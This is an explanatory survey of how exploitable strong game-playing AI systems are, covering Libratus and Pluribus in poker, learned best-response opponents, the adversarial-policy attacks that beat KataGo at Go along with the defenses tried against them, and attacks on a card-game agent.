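In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialise in two-player no-limit hold'em. It won 147 mbb per hand, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

Libratus's strategy changed during the match, so no single exploitability figure could describe it throughout. Each day it recorded the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals used most, and picked out those that were common and far from any size it had planned for. Overnight it computed replies to about three of them and added the ones that were ready by morning, so the professionals' attempts to find weaknesses helped to repair them.

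Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability of Libratus's main technique, subgame solving, in smaller games, but they give no figure for Libratus itself. Libratus stores a strategy for a simplified version of poker and follows it early in a hand. Later, it solves a more detailed version of what remains. "Unsafe" subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the stored strategy up to that point. "Safe" subgame solving tries to ensure that the opponent is no better off, whatever cards they hold and however they have played.

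*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the danger with a coin that only player one sees. Player one can sell the coin, which earns 0.50 for heads and costs 0.50 for tails, or gamble. In a gamble, player two guesses which side is up, and the loser pays 1. Suppose that in the stored strategy, player one gambles with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. The coin is then heads in 60% of gambles, so the unsafe method always guesses heads. Player one can respond by selling every head and gambling with every tail, for an average of 0.75. If player two instead guessed heads a quarter of the time, gambling would earn player one the same as selling for either side of the coin, and player one would average 0.

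For the poker tests, they cut the game to two or three betting rounds with a few bet sizes, which made exact calculation possible. The results are in mbb per hand:

| Game | Stored strategy only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round game | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round game | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in each game. Unsafe solving reduced it further in one game but increased it almost tenfold in another. These figures come from the Libratus paper. The paper on subgame solving gives 9.13, 0.55 and 2.26 for the small game, exactly a tenth of the Libratus values, so one paper probably has a misplaced decimal point. The ratios between the methods are the same in both papers.

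In a further two-round test, one player could bet three-quarters of the pot, a size missing from the other player's simplified game. Rounding that bet to a size in the simplified game left the second player exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand. Solving the rest of the hand again after each such bet reduced this to 119. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) also used a two-round game to measure a method that needs less computation because it stops searching before the end of the hand. This method was more exploitable than rounding the bet when it allowed for only one way the opponent might play beyond the stopping point, but its exploitability fell as it allowed for more ways.

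None of these numbers applies to Libratus in the full game. It still rounded unfamiliar bets in the first two betting rounds, and it used unsafe solving once in each hand that reached the third. Brown and Sandholm proved that safe solving with accurate estimates comes close to the best a program can do by changing only the later parts of its strategy. But how good that result is depends on the stored strategy for the early rounds, and they didn't measure its exploitability in the full game.

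Their tests against Baby Tartanian8 also show why match winnings should be treated separately from exploitability. The stored strategy alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand. After the researchers removed actions with very low probabilities from the last two rounds, the strategy won by 18 ± 21. They note that this adjustment tends to help against opponents who don't adapt but makes a program more predictable, and so more exploitable. The full version of Libratus didn't use the adjustment in those rounds and won by 63 ± 28.

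### Pluribus and games with more than two players

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In the one against five professionals, Pluribus won 47.7 mbb per hand after adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25. This result was significant in the paper's one-tailed test, though a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including those would have raised the win rate to 50.9.

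In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32.7, with a standard error of 14.9. Ferguson's loss of 25.2 wasn't statistically significant.

Pluribus has no exploitability figure in the two-player sense, because equilibrium play no longer protects a player from losing on average when there are more than two players. Whatever a player gives up by leaving equilibrium goes to the opponent in a two-player game, but with three players it can go to the third, and the player who stayed at equilibrium may lose as well.

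Players can also do badly when each of them follows an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. With three players on a clock face, one might pick 12 from the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, another 5 from the equilibrium 1, 5 and 9, and the last 6 from the equilibrium 2, 6 and 10. The players at 5 and 6 are then side by side, and the player at 5 would do better at 3. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

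Brown and Sandholm therefore wanted Pluribus to beat strong human players consistently rather than to reach an equilibrium, and they judged it by its results.

The score that Ganzfried uses, the most that any one player could gain by switching strategies, also applies to six-player poker. It describes all six strategies together, so Pluribus can be scored only alongside five specified opponents, and the natural choice is five copies of itself. Six copies would each win zero on average across the seats, so whatever a player who replaced one copy won on average from the other five would be a lower bound on the score. Ferguson and Elias each lost to five copies, so their results didn't establish a positive lower bound.

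Exact scores are available only for much smaller games. Ganzfried's 2026 experiments use three-player Kuhn poker with five or six cards. The five-card version has only 20 information sets per player, yet he knows of no exact algorithm that can find its equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization, which isn't guaranteed to approach equilibrium with three players, did very well there for a few hundred iterations and then got significantly worse.

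His own method repeatedly adjusts all the strategies to reduce the players' possible gains. He scored two versions by the largest of those gains, and the version that reduced their sum did better than the one that reduced the largest. In the five-card game, the first scored 0.0016 and the second 0.0236. His best results, below 0.0001, came from starting with fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the others' average past play.

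## Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Local best response depends on formulas written for poker, so it can't test a program that plays Go. A more general method is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers freeze the program they are testing, called the victim, so that it stops learning. The victim's replies then have fixed probabilities, which makes the game a single-player problem for the opponent. A perfect solution would be the best response. Training produces an imperfect one, called a learned best response, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability.

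Timbers and colleagues train their opponent with a method called ISMCTS-BR, which combines a neural network with search. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations of the game:

1. It samples the victim's hidden cards from the victim's range, which it tracks in the same way as local best response. Games without hidden information skip this step.
2. On its own turns, it tries moves that look promising or that it has rarely explored.
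3. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's actual strategy.
4. When it reaches a new position, its network estimates the final result.

The program then picks a move according to how often the simulations tried it, and the network learns from these choices and from the results of finished games. In ordinary self-play, the search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does. Step 3 uses the victim's real behaviour instead, so the search can favour a move that would be bad against a good player but this victim answers wrongly.

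### Checks against exact values

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on cases where they could calculate the right answer. The table gives their NashConv results, in mbb per hand, for three simple players in two-player limit hold'em.

| Victim | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
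| Plays at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

They also built rough equilibrium strategies for seven small games by stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm after ten rounds. The learned opponents recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv.

The method is general and can miss weaknesses that a specialised one finds. It did less well against the no-limit poker program Slumbot, winning 1,259 mbb per hand from a reconstruction of the 2016 version, while local best response, a specialised method, won 4,020 from the original.

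Training an opponent also shows how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a strategy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven rounds of the same algorithm has 1.01, but the learned opponent took much longer to exploit the second.

### Attacking AlphaZero in Go

AlphaZero is a DeepMind method that learns a game by playing against itself. Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style Go programs that differed in how they learned to predict the winner. One won only 23% of its games against the other but was harder to exploit. Opponents trained to exploit the programs beat it about 20% of the time and the other about 40% of the time.

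Those figures depended heavily on the training schedule. The researchers next trained an opponent against AlphaZero using one simulation per move, then raised the number in stages to 800. They reported a win rate of around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives separate figures of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. By either account, the first attack had missed much of the weakness. The researchers' published paper reports no attack on a chess program, so its evidence about AlphaZero comes only from Go.

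### Cost of attack

Unlike the poker figures, these win rates don't measure exploitability. Go has no chance or hidden information, and the scoring rules in these experiments rule out ties, so the same colour always wins under perfect play. A program that always makes the same move in the same position will, with the winning colour, either beat every opponent or lose to some sequence of moves that an opponent can repeat. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, its exploitability with that colour is either 0 or 1 − (−1) = 2. With the other colour it is 0, because even perfect play loses. The average over the two colours is therefore either 0 or 1.

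No known program plays Go perfectly, so a champion and a beginner who made no random choices would both have an exploitability of 1. The effort an opponent needs to find a winning line is a more informative measure.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines the difficulty of attacking a victim as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games. The opponent may use no more computing power per move than the victim. Nobody can try every training method, so the known attack that needs the least computing power to train gives an upper bound on this difficulty. Relying on a weak attack therefore underestimates exploitability and overestimates the difficulty of attack, making the victim look more robust than it is.

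A 50% win rate is a natural threshold, because a program wins half its games against a copy of itself. Reaching it needs no more compute than training the victim did, and no training at all if the attacker can copy the victim's network.

Retraining a similar program or building a better one would meet the definition without exposing any particular flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an opponent that beats the victim but loses to players the victim would beat. Such an opponent is an adversarial policy, a learned best response that wins by causing its victim to make mistakes rather than by playing well in general.

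### The passing attack on KataGo

They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to check those suggestions. Researchers measure the search in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained an attacker, starting from a small, untrained network, in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and whenever it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger copy. To save computing power, the attacker's search usually modelled KataGo as playing without search.

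The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the areas around them, so it lost.

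In games between people, the players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Some observers argued that KataGo had learned, or its operators had configured it, to pass in the human way. Wang and colleagues rejected this explanation because they had switched off the features for human-style play and KataGo receives the rules as an input. The rules they used were at least as common in its training as any other set, though its developer, David Wu, estimated their share at between a few percent and 20%, depending on which minor variations count. KataGo did lose under those rules, but the losses are weak evidence of how it would perform with human scoring, where it could reasonably evaluate the same position as won.

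The researchers fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside permanently safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The fix barely changed KataGo's ordinary strength, but it created another weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so passing can be the right move. In one example, the original program passed and won by 8.5 points, while the repaired version had to play and lost by 25.5.

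### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo. This attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version and 95.7% against the repaired one. More search helped KataGo only gradually. The attacker won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, with 50 games in each test. At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

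Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later put the share at 10% because they used a higher estimate for KataGo.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by becoming a stronger Go player. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

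People have used cyclic attacks against other leading programs too, including the closed-source FineArt. The trained attacker transferred far less well, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Pelrine could adapt the idea to a new opponent, but the attacker's search still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo.

### Three defenses

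In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues developed two defenses and tested them alongside later KataGo networks that had more of this training. The last column of the table below compares the attacker's total training with the victim's.

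| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defense | Cyclic, from the same contest | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
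| After nine rounds of defense | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. The attack works less well than cyclic attacks when KataGo searches deeply.

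For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker, but it still lost to slightly different versions of the cyclic attack. An attacker trained separately from these rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its training stopped making progress. The defense also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of games against the final one at 4,096 visits.

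The third defense tested whether convolutions caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network builds up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might misjudge very large groups. A reader replying to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post on the attacks, also suspected convolutions. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached top human level at 32,768 visits but was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so convolutions can't be the whole explanation. The 467% in the table looks high because this victim had only 563 GPU-days of training and the attacker's total includes the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attacker took about 409 GPU-days, less than training the victim.

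KataGo is still widely used. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls it the leading Go program, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to analyse positions. The win rates above are for networks released by May 2024 and may not hold for newer ones.

### Attacks on a card game

Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game designed for AI competitions. Its 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network and no search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built a rival that samples possible hidden cards, plans a turn against each sample and picks the plan with the best average result. This kind of search isn't guaranteed to approach equilibrium, so it might have made the rival easier to exploit.

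Rubin trained an attacker against each frozen program. Both sides had identical decks and took turns going first, so perfect play would win half the games. An attacker's win rate above 50% therefore gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

| Victim | Attacker's win rate after training | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 40.1 points |
| Search with 16 samples | 61.9% | 11.9 points |
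| Search with 64 samples | 69.3% | 19.3 points |

The search programs in the attack tests were probably stronger than ByteRL. They knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and a search program with this knowledge won 59.6% of games against ByteRL. Next to the two programs, Rubin lists lower head-to-head win rates against ByteRL, 50.5% and 56.6%, but both come from programs that used 64 samples, with different assumptions about the opponent's deck. The listed rates therefore don't show that a program level with ByteRL was far less exploitable, or that the stronger search setting was the more exploitable of the two.

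The attack results still favour search, but it is much less clear that 64 samples are worse than 16, because the study gives one attack result per program and no range from repeated runs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows why a single run is weak evidence. It tested six defenses for other reinforcement-learning programs against 432 attackers with different training settings, and the settings that worked best against one defense were rarely the best against another. Rubin also gave the attackers a fixed pool of 32 decks and did not attack the version that narrowly beat ByteRL under competition conditions.

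### Does strength bring robustness?

Wang and colleagues conclude that making a program stronger on average does not by itself make it safe in the worst case. KataGo is good evidence for this, since it was far stronger than any human and still lost to a program that amateurs can beat.

One objection is that the attackers had unusual access, because they could query the victim as often as they liked and it never changed in response. This access mattered for discovering the attack, since KataGo had been public from 2019 and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. But once the attack was known, people could use it without access to the network. Regular updates help against a fixed attacker, but both teams restored much of the attack's success by training the attacker further. Neither team tested a victim that learned during the attack, which Tseng and colleagues suggest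 as a possible defense.

A second objection is that search and defensive training do make attacks harder. The attacker that won 75% of games against the May 2024 network needed 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker, which won 97%. The computing power used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so the attacker still needed only around 10% as much as KataGo. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, cut the original attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points. Wang and colleagues think much more defensive training might eventually make attacks impractical. The nine-round experiment suggests that this would take a lot of computing power, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

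Go may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. ByteRL's losses show that the problem occurs outside Go too, but there are too few examples to tell how common it is. The way a program learns may matter more than the game. In self-play, a program mostly plays opponents that share its blind spots, so it may never have to correct them. Cepheus is both strong and hard to exploit, but its method, counterfactual regret minimization, is difficult to scale to games as large as Go. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, uses a different method of approaching equilibrium that works in even larger games. Both Go teams call this a promising alternative, but neither attacked DeepNash.
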